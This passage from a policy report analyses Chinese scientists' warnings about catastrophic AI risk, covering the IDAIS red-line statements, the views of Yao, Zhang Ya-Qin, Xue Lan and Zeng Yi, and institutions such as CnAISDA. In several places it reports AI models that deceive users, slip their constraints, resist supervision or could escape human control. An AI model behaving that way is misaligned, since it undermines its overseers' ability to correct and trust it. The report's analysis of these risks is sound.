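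American companies have shown a milder interest in the same subject. In August 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026), the signatories asked for more money for defence, shared intelligence about threats, and responsible access to models. MLex's summary mentions no legal limits on releases. The letter is a statement by institutions, so it adds no chief executive to the list of public voices.

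### Which company leaders signed

No one on the Ditchley list ran a company that develops frontier AI.

Besides Zhang Peng, three people from Chinese business signed in Beijing. Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, is also a company leader, but RealAI does not compete to build the most capable models. Li Hang signed as head of research at ByteDance, which makes him a senior employee. Edward Tian signed as founder of an investment firm and chairman of AsiaInfo, a software group, and is better described as an investor than as the head of an AI company.

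Tang Jie signed the Venice statement, which lists him as chief scientist of Zhipu and professor at Tsinghua, a year before the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Venice statement is narrower than the Global Call and makes his concern clearer. Its opening paragraph says that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". Tang should therefore count as a public voice on this risk, even if he speaks mainly as a scientist.

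Tian Tian signed again in Shanghai, and Zhu Yibo signed as co-founder of StepFun. Zhu is the only founder of a leading Chinese model company other than Zhipu on any of the first four lists. His signature is notable because the text states that some existing AI systems undermine human control and calls for compulsory safety evaluations, which would apply to companies such as his. But the list gives him no executive post, and StepFun's better-known founder, Jiang Daxin, did not sign. Zhu is best treated as a borderline case, closer to Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who signed the Global Call, than to a chief executive.

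Almost nobody from the American AI industry is on these lists. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai as head of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement of 2023, and also listed himself as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. Because he only advises xAI, his signature is little evidence of whether Elon Musk, who runs the company, would sign. The first four lists include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, and no chief executive of an American AI company.

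Tsinghua University names only the four founders in its articles on the London meeting, so it is unclear whether any company leader attended. The four earlier meetings together included three Chinese company leaders (Zhang Peng, Tang Jie and Tian Tian), one borderline case and no American company leaders.

The setting explains at least part of why Chinese company leaders look bolder than American ones on this evidence alone. Two of the four meetings took place in China, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin could invite people they knew, such as their Tsinghua colleague Tang. Dario Amodei has less need of a joint statement because newspapers around the world will report on an essay he publishes. Still, the lists show that a Chinese founder could sign. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines and was still running Zhipu a year and a half later, when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

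Other Chinese executives heard the same warnings in private. The Beijing participants discussed existential risk with chief executives on the second day, and those in Shanghai presented their statement to senior executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS does not name the executives or report what they answered. At least some of them stayed silent in public even though the danger had been explained to them. No one from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax signed any of the first four texts.

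### What the statements have achieved

None of the five statements is binding. The signers cannot pass a law or halt a training run, and a company leader who signs does not commit the company to anything.

Much of the wording is also too loose to enforce. An inspector applying the Beijing list would have to decide when an AI system has gained power "unduly", or how much help with a weapon is "substantial". The signers acknowledged in the same document that researchers still had to develop methods to make the red lines operational. Two and a half years later, the rule on power-seeking still has no agreed measure.

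The organisers have responded partly by adding detail. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), their press release from Venice, they devoted that meeting to mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing red lines. The London text is more specific still and includes compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This detail is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but the statements still lack legal force, which scientists cannot give them.

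Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Like IDAIS, Pugwash could not bind anyone, but Gardels credits it with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other agreements. He argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can offset the companies and governments that are racing ahead.

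The comparison suggests that such meetings can help, but it is also a reason for patience, since the test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference. "Disinterested" is too generous, however, for a group that included the chief scientist of Zhipu. Cold War governments could also count missiles and detect explosions, while nobody can yet inspect a rival's AI model in a comparable way. The Venice signers acknowledged this when they asked for research on verification.

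Zhang Ya-Qin made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence, saying in the Venice press release that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a source when writing policies and regulations. He did not name any policy, and as a founder of the dialogues he has an interest in their appearing influential.

Similar wording in Chinese documents is poor evidence for his claim. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), an annual event in Shanghai backed by the central government, calls for AI to always remain under human control and mentions threats to critical infrastructure. It resembles the London text of three months earlier. But the science ministry's expert committee was already asking for permanent human control in 2021, before IDAIS existed. MIRI also quotes the Chinese foreign ministry in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley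 meeting, supporting talks at the United Nations on an international institution for AI. The scientists and the state may have agreed on these points from the start.

A more promising sign of the dialogues' influence is a set of guidelines that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025, within days of the Shanghai meeting. The guidelines cover self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, which is close to the Beijing list. They also combine red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signers proposed, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against both. Researchers from the laboratory had signed in Venice, and both organisations had people among the Shanghai signers, so the dialogues probably played some part. But Western companies already used such thresholds, and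 the Venice signers said their proposal built on them.

IDAIS has had less visible influence on the rules that Chinese companies have accepted. CAICT helps run the safety pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024. It released a new version at the Shanghai conference of July 2025, days after two of its people had signed the IDAIS text. By then, five more companies had joined. In the new version, companies promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess misuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the pledge does not define those frontier risks. CAICT had probably finished the wording before the IDAIS meeting began, but the Beijing red lines had already been public for sixteen months.

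Outside China, the statements have mostly reached other expert documents. The ITU cites the Ditchley and Beijing texts in its governance report. All four founders and Xue Lan sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international text on safety research with chapters on interrupting AI systems and on human oversight. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for "clear and verifiable red lines" two months after the Shanghai signers had asked for verifiable ones, and several people signed both. These links are signs of an active network of experts, but a government could ignore all of these documents.

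The Venice request to keep safety separate from the competition over capabilities has been the hardest to meet. Before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that participants on both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems, and said the rivalry between the two governments made it harder to agree on rules. One of the Chinese groups was from the Tsinghua institute for AI governance that Xue Lan was directing when he signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

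## What Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have said

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi each signed at least two of the IDAIS statements. Their differences are hard to see in those texts because a joint statement has to suit everyone who signs it. All four have also spoken for themselves, and they don't all fear the same thing or, in some cases, propose compatible remedies.

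### Andrew Yao

Yao comes from Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. He left a career at American universities to join Tsinghua in 2004, as Jin recounts in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (2025). He leads an institute there whose undergraduate "Yao Class" supplies graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups, and he also leads a newer College of AI. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, as Singer and colleagues note. His standing makes it safer for him than for most people in China to raise an unwelcome subject.

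He made his starkest remark in July 2024, to Chinese and foreign guests at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He said that people had suddenly discovered how to make "a new species" many times stronger than themselves, and asked whether anyone could be sure of living with it. He said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and that there was absolutely no question about it. The destruction, he said, might come from the nature of the machine or from malicious people who used it.

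Yao's prediction depends on nobody acting, so it is more a call for action than a prophecy. Even so, "absolutely no question" is a very confident claim about machines that nobody has built, and he doesn't explain how the elimination would happen in the passage that Singer and colleagues quote. His prediction also relies heavily on the word "species", which implies that an AI system would have its own interests and compete with others for room, and that is the point in dispute.

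At the same conference, Yao also said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage. Sun used only this remark in the headline of *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (2024). Yao was also hopeful about the economy, saying that world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if AI made everyone ten times as productive.

In June 2025 Yao warned more specifically about deception. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, in a remark MIRI quotes from the South China Morning Post. He also called for attention to "existential risks". The last of the Beijing red lines also addresses deception. Yao described it as a future danger, but the Shanghai statement he signed a month later dealt with problems in existing systems.

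Yao gave a better argument that July, when Jin interviewed him at WAIC for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He said that artificial general intelligence was coming faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. This worry comes from his own field. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, and can state the maximum number of steps it will need. Nobody can give a comparable proof of what a large neural network, which engineers train on examples until it performs well, will do with a new input.

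This argument is more persuasive than the remark about a new species because it doesn't depend on any forecast about machine minds. But it isn't enough to make the whole case for catastrophe. A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody knows how to write "never harms people" as a specification. Most ordinary software also runs without such proofs, and people tolerate this because they can switch it off and repair it. Yao therefore also has to assume that people may be unable to correct a very capable system. For this he relied on others, telling Jin that several experts expected machines smarter than humans to be hard to control.

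In the interview he proposed "safety governance" as the remedy, and he thought people everywhere could live better if governments got it right. He recommended Shanghai, where he heads a research institute, as a world centre for this work. He named no rule that a company would have to obey, but the statements he wrote with others, including the London declaration of April 2026, do propose limits on developers.

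### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang came to the subject from industry. He worked at Microsoft, where he started the Great Wall Plan, a programme to train Chinese engineers, and later became president of Baidu. He became dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), and by May 2026 the university was describing him as the institute's founding dean. AIR reports that he has received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, the state's highest honour for foreign experts who have helped China modernise.

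Zhang made his best-known remark in 2023, while speaking about AI. He said that every technology is like nuclear technology, and that people, given the choice, might have done best "not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". Wasil and Durgin include this among their examples of Chinese concern about extreme risk. The remark is gloomy but vague, because Zhang was talking about every technology, not just AI, and did not say what harm he expected.

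The comparison also has a practical weakness. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because the materials are scarce and leave traces. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world almost without trace. If he was right, AI is as dangerous as Zhang suggested but harder to police than nuclear weapons.

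In 2026 Zhang and the other London signers used a nuclear comparison for a different purpose. They wrote that the Chernobyl disaster had crippled the nuclear industry worldwide and still affects civilian nuclear power, although modern reactors are far safer. They argued that a serious AI disaster would destroy public trust in the same way and waste the technology's benefits. A chief executive could accept this argument without believing that AI could cause human extinction, because it concerns the future of the industry.

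Zhang wrote at more length for Chinese scientists in 2025, in an editorial for the Chinese-language journal *Science & Technology Review*. He listed four problems:

- The risk that people will misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has risen from "low" to "medium". He did not say whose scale this was.
- Models deceive their users, slip out of their constraints and resist human supervision, and these problems become especially marked when developers bring out new versions.
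- AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, are hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, above all in scientific research or in the control of critical infrastructure.
- The world's ability to respond is weakening, because regulation lags behind the technology and geopolitics obstructs cooperation.

The list is much more precise than the remark about uranium, and it shows that Zhang also names catastrophic risks when writing for Chinese readers. But the editorial's title means "Seize the great opportunity of artificial intelligence", and only one of its five numbered parts deals with risk. Most of the rest reads like a briefing for investors. Zhang predicted that by 2026 between eight and ten companies worldwide would dominate frontier models, three or four of them Chinese. He expected more than a tenth of new cars to be able to drive themselves in most conditions by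 2030. He looked forward to agents turning from tools into "intelligent partners", and he urged Chinese companies to compete on efficiency and low prices.

The specific demands on developers come from the joint statements rather than his editorial. The London signers wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that the defenders could repair weak points before a wider release. They also wanted developers to check the identity of users of the models with the strongest cyberattack capabilities. Until better defences exist, they said, only vetted users such as researchers at approved institutions should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. They proposed graded oversight similar to the safety levels for biology laboratories, with early access for the authorities, so that developers would not make the most serious judgements alone.

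Zhang has emphasised different sides of open-source AI in his two roles. In the editorial, he expected about 80 per cent of the industry to be open source and praised openness for spreading knowledge and lowering the barriers to innovation. About half a year later, in London, he signed a warning that nobody can recall a frontier open-weight model after its release. These views are compatible if, for instance, only the most capable models are kept closed, but Zhang didn't make that distinction in the editorial, which mentions only the benefits of open models.

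Zhang could be counted as a company voice, because he thinks in terms of markets and competitors and directed an institute with "industry" in its name. But he was no longer running Baidu when he made any of these statements, and a rule that delays the release of models would affect him far less than the company's present chief executive. His case is a little like that of Geoffrey Hinton, who became famous for his warnings after he left Google in 2023. Zhang's example suggests that someone can have a career in Chinese industry and still take catastrophic risk seriously. It doesn't show whether he thought the same while he was at Baidu, or whether he could have said so.

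### Xue Lan

Unlike the other three, Xue is a policy scholar. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on Chinese regulation, studies how other countries regulate AI and holds international conferences where frontier risks come up. He has other foreign contacts as dean of Schwarzman College, where about 80 per cent of the master's students come from outside China.

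Xue Lan's main contribution is the phrase "global public good" as a description of AI safety. It appeared in a report that several Chinese institutions published in July 2024, and Singer and colleagues identify Xue as the report's lead drafter. Two months later he signed the Venice statement, which has the same phrase in its title. The phrase may well have come from the Chinese report, although experts in other countries could easily have had the same idea, since economists have long used the term.

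Economists call something a public good, such as a lighthouse, if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. If one country's researchers find a reliable way to control a powerful AI system, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the expense to others, and too little safety research gets done. The standard answer is to share both the funding and the results.

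Calling safety a public good also helps China diplomatically, because it implies that a few rich countries have no right to set the rules alone, and the Chinese government objects to American dominance. The economic argument is sound whatever the diplomatic motive, but it works much better for safety methods than for restraint. A country that holds back its own companies puts itself at a disadvantage that a rival can exploit, even if the result is called a public good.

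Xue has spoken mostly about institutions. On 29 April 2026 he and Zeng joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a panel whose title included the words "existential threat". Xue said the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", while Zeng talked about catastrophe. Their tone already differed in 2021, when the ministry committee that Xue chaired warned against exaggerating ethical risks as well as underestimating them.

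MIRI names Xue, Yao and Zeng as scientists who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. For Xue, this is fair only if one counts texts he co-wrote or co-signed, such as the *Science* article, which warns of irreversible loss of control. MIRI quotes only one remark of his own, the complaint about fragmented agreements.

There is a good case for his approach, because a government doesn't need to know the probability of a disaster before it sets up a body to report incidents or a telephone line to a rival government. But officials who expect loss of control within five years should accept much more expensive measures than officials who expect deepfakes and lost jobs, and an adviser who talks only about coordination doesn't help them choose.

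### Zeng Yi

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of China's national expert committee on AI governance. He has also sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. He has made the extinction argument more directly than the other three, and did so at the United Nations.

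Zeng spoke at the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023. Singer and colleagues give the date as 18 October in a footnote, but the Council's official record confirms July. In that record Zeng says, "Both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". He presented this as his personal view. Other sources word the statement differently. MIRI quotes a version from the state newspaper Global Times, in which AI might replace humankind as well as cause its extinction, and the summary on UN Web TV differs slightly from both.

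His reasoning about the near term is unusual because he thinks today's AI understands nothing. He told the Council that current systems only seem intelligent, and he called it misleading for a chatbot to write "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He saw a danger that such a system could exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what humans, death and life are. He also warned against letting AI conduct negotiations between countries, since it might amplify deception and distrust, and he insisted that humans always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. Presumably he meant that machines could push people into a war. He didn't spell out the steps, and "extinction" is a strong word for a danger he described so briefly.

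His long-term argument is clearer. He said that people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades. Humans may also have to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment, he said. In a passage from elsewhere that year, which Wasil and Durgin quote, he said a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people if they can't be kind to other forms of life.

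That argument only works if a superintelligence would take its morals from human conduct or care about fairness. A machine with some unrelated goal might harm people or leave them alone, however they treated ants. The image is still useful for showing how a machine could harm people without hostility, since people who destroy an anthill to build a road usually have nothing against ants.

Zeng asked the Council to set up a working group on AI for peace and security. It would cover near-term and long-term dangers, and its scientists could agree on the facts more easily than diplomats. But Mozambique's deputy foreign minister favoured negotiating a treaty if "credible evidence" of an existential risk emerged, which implies that he had not yet seen any.

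The other invited expert that morning was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He warned that AI could help people build biological weapons, that nobody understood how the systems worked and that governments should not leave their development to companies alone. He did not mention extinction. This was the one debate in which a Chinese scientist and an American company founder both spoke, and the scientist gave the more extreme warning. That fits the claim about Chinese academics well, and it also shows that founders of American AI companies don't always mention extinction.

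Zeng returned to the subject in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in English in February 2026. He defined superintelligence as something that surpasses people in every respect and is like a living being, with its own consciousness. Humans would be unable to understand many of its thoughts, he said, and so would find them harder to control. He hoped for a "superaltruistic" machine and asked what would happen if it were "super-malevolent". He said even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could cause a catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error.

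Zeng did not expect the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to prevent this in a superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer. He thought the ordinary cycle of attacking, defending and re-testing a model could deal with privacy leaks and disinformation. But he wanted a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and not merely follow rules from outside.

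The obvious difficulty with this ambitious idea is that if people can't understand the machine's thoughts, they also can't check whether its altruism is real, and if it isn't, they have no outside rules to fall back on. Zeng's remedy is therefore hard to reconcile with the demand for permanent human control in Chinese policy documents and with the red lines that IDAIS scientists want to enforce through tests. He may see it as a supplement to control, since he also called for safety guardrails and comprehensive assessment. But someone who expects the machine to be incomprehensible might reasonably prefer not to build it.

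Zeng told an interviewer that it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety than to chase quick success into an irreversible situation. He said that countries with advanced AI had a special duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence, and he wanted an effective international institution to coordinate governance. He also praised Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, so he was not opposing the government. At the April panel with Sanders, he told the Americans that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

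### Where the four disagree

They disagree most clearly about pace. Zeng wants people to slow down. Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, yet in his editorial that year he urged readers to seize the opportunity and expected agents' overall abilities to grow tenfold every year. These positions are compatible only if developers can rapidly improve autonomous agents and still stop short of superintelligence. Zhang didn't explain where they would stop.

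They also differ in how they describe AI. Yao calls it a new species, while Zeng considers today's models mere tools but sees future superintelligence as a kind of living being. Zhang's editorial is about misuse and disobedient agents, and relies on neither idea. These differences affect the remedy. Yao says AI lacks proofs of safe behaviour, which would be valuable whether or not a machine has a mind. Zeng's plan requires a machine that can feel empathy, and nobody knows how to build or recognise one.

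Xue's approach is compatible with any of these views of the risk, since an international agreement on testing would help against both terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. This probably explains why four people with such different ideas can sign the same documents, but it also means that readers can't learn much from the documents about what each of them believes.

### Other Chinese academics

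Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an "influential minority". Their collection of statements can't show how small the minority is, because they looked for ones that acknowledged extreme risks and left aside the debate about how likely those risks are. Scientists who find the danger far-fetched also have little reason to give speeches about it, so sceptics are harder to find.

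One open critic, Dong (2025), writes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying leads. Dong begins by observing that experts at one conference after another agree that AI may threaten human survival, and then their countries go back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is truly existential, even survival can't unite humanity.

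Dong argues that AI risk is "constructed". Nuclear weapons have measurable effects such as blast and radiation, and climate scientists have agreed indicators, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest AI risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Countries and companies therefore define the risk in ways that suit them. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies look like indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics, where they have regulatory experience, and China talks about a global public good. Companies stress the problems they are best at solving. Dong concludes that one worldwide framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would rather see different models of governance compete and inform each other.

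This directly challenges Zhang's nuclear comparison and treats Xue's favourite phrase as one more national narrative. It is a shrewd description of how people talk about AI but a weak argument against taking extinction seriously, because a company can profit from warning about a real danger. The puzzle also has a simpler solution. Countries fail to cooperate even on climate change, which Dong accepts is measurable, because each gains by leaving the effort to others. Dong doesn't deny the danger outright and still wants technical research and contingency plans, but advises the public not to be "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies". Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, argued in April 2025 for American and Chinese cooperation on the "existential risks of AI", so people within a single Tsinghua institution disagree.

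Other scientists accept some version of the danger but reject slowing down. Huang Tiejun of Peking University signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. But according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he said in a 2025 interview that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp and should build stronger shields instead. He has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not become a major producer of safety research.

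Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Development can continue at any speed as long as safety keeps up. There is no common unit for the two, so outsiders would struggle to contradict a company that claimed to be on the line. Zhou backs the idea with money and staff, and his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

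Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua academician, calls the trouble with unreliable AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". He wants a new generation of systems that combine knowledge with data, which he expects to be more robust and easier to explain than today's neural networks. He also sees a basic conflict between intelligence and obedience, arguing that machines cannot become intelligent unless people allow them some freedom and initiative. If he is right, permanent human control is partly incompatible with very capable AI, which should trouble the IDAIS signers more than Dong's essay does.

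In the spring of 2025 Zhu Songchun, another leading AI scientist, warned instead of "chaotic investment" in AI and called for advances in theory and philosophy rather than following Western paths, as Cai reported in *‘Giving machines a heart’* (2025). Scholars at Fudan University accept that the risk from superintelligence is existential but recommend "ethical contracts" between humans and robots. Their proposal is closer to Zeng's hope for a moral machine than to inspecting AI systems against a list of red lines.

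## How the scientists' warnings reach the Chinese state

The Chinese scientists who warn about AI have several ways to reach officials, and since 2024 official documents have contained some of the same warnings. It is unclear whether the scientists persuaded the state, because Chinese leaders rarely say whose advice they took and had their own reasons to take up the subject.

### CnAISDA and its launch in Paris

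The scientists' most visible success at home is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the AI summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. China had no such institute, and some of its experts wanted one.

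Several Chinese speakers said so in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A month later the Party leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years. The leadership didn't say which risks it meant. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", but a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that the work should include "frontier safety technology". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began setting up institutions and websites, apparently hoping to become China's official institute.

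Zeng Yi knew something about the plan before the public did. In September 2024, a slide in his speech at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. He may have helped design the network or only heard about it, but either way he was close to the people who designed it.

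CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. In the launch document, the founders called for scientific agreement on red lines and agreed warning signs that an AI system could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version also uses both adjectives. The founders wanted the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so on this point the Chinese founders were closer to the original purpose of such institutes.

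CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the think tank that helps run the company safety pledge. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among the members, because it belongs to the industry ministry and had played little part in international discussions of AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industrial interests. They describe the members as universities, state-backed research centres and ministry research groups, so the companies that build China's leading models have no obvious place in the network.

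Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. The network's main public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, though her name was not on its website when Singer and colleagues studied it. Fu introduced the network in Paris and in a South China Morning Post article, where she called it China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support. She had worked on the subject since at least 2019, when she led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and controllability.

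In the same article, Fu disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source AI, although both had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her position suited Chinese companies, which release many open models. That doesn't make it insincere, but it shows that someone in China can warn about catastrophic risk without opposing the industry's main commercial strategy.

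### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it could independently test companies' models, as the British and American institutes do. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that its founders were adapting the message to each audience.

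Some members test models for dangerous abilities, such as advising users how to make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They were already doing this before they joined the network, so it is not evidence that the network gave them any new power.

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to be explicitly about safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before.

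Singer and colleagues had said beforehand that the conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but his main points were very similar to those of his speech a year earlier. The organisers published an action plan with detailed proposals on safety testing and emergency response, but the plan named no government body to carry them out.

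In July 2026 China hosted the signing of an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its members will be governments, and its main aim is to help developing countries with AI. If Chinese leaders backed CnAISDA only to gain a place in world discussions of AI, they now have a much larger organisation for that purpose and need the professors' network less.

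### Advisers with direct access

Zheng Nanning, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had the most senior audience of any of these scientists. On 25 April 2025 he briefed the Politburo at its second study session on AI. According to the official summary, which Singer and colleagues quote, the leaders acknowledged "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". But most of the session seems to have been about growth. Beijing Review's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called for self-reliance, nationwide mobilisation of resources and an emphasis on applications.

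Zheng explained his own fears three months later at WAIC. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. Once AI controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. These warnings took up one slide of a talk about other matters, and he had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier AI.

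Zheng's Politburo briefing and his warning are both documented, but nobody has published what he told the leaders about risk. He may have given them the same warning in April or developed it afterwards.

When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton visited China that July, he and Yao met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Two American technology veterans, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, joined them. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. In the official account of that meeting, Hinton says that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Concordia AI thinks he probably discussed loss of control with both officials, but the accounts don't record which dangers he named. Chinese official texts had already been calling for human control since at least 2021.

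Officials already know Yu Xiaohui because he heads CAICT, a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry. At the CnAISDA session in 2025, he warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin has named the same four dangers, but CAICT can act on a warning because it evaluates models, advises on policy and helps to write standards.

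Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new version of CAICT's safety benchmark, released in February 2026. It covers deception, loss of control, a model's awareness of itself and misuse in dangerous fields, alongside older tests for harmful content. The results that CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new list, and it's unclear when CAICT will test for the rest and publish the results.

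Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely to happen soon. The think tank may be CAICT, since it also published tests of coding models. Experts inside the system can evidently recognise the danger and still advise officials to deal with other problems first.

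Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most useful formal position. In March 2026 he became chair of a new working group on AI safety at TC260, the committee that writes most of China's important standards in this field. His deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the public security ministry, a state centre for security evaluation and CAICT. At their first meeting he urged the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

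TC260 published its priorities for the year four days later. None is specifically about catastrophe, though the safety of AI agents and safeguards for models could help to prevent a loss of control. The list also includes data protection and chatbots that imitate people. A chairman who shares the ministry officials' worries about fraud and data leaks still has to spend much of his time on those problems.

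Zhou has had one clear success with officials. In his speech at the CnAISDA session, Huo praised Zhou's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking. Officials rarely credit one of these scientists with an idea in public. The 45-degree law is one of the easiest ideas for a government to accept, because it sets no limit on the speed of development.

Legal scholars offer another route for these warnings. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences keeps updating a model AI law, and another at the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in 2024. In the spring of 2026, both groups highlighted extreme risks. The Academy group wants developers to monitor their models and take technical measures against catastrophic crises that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. Neither draft has legal force, and it was still unclear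 that spring whether China would pass a comprehensive AI law.

### Loss of control in the three safety frameworks

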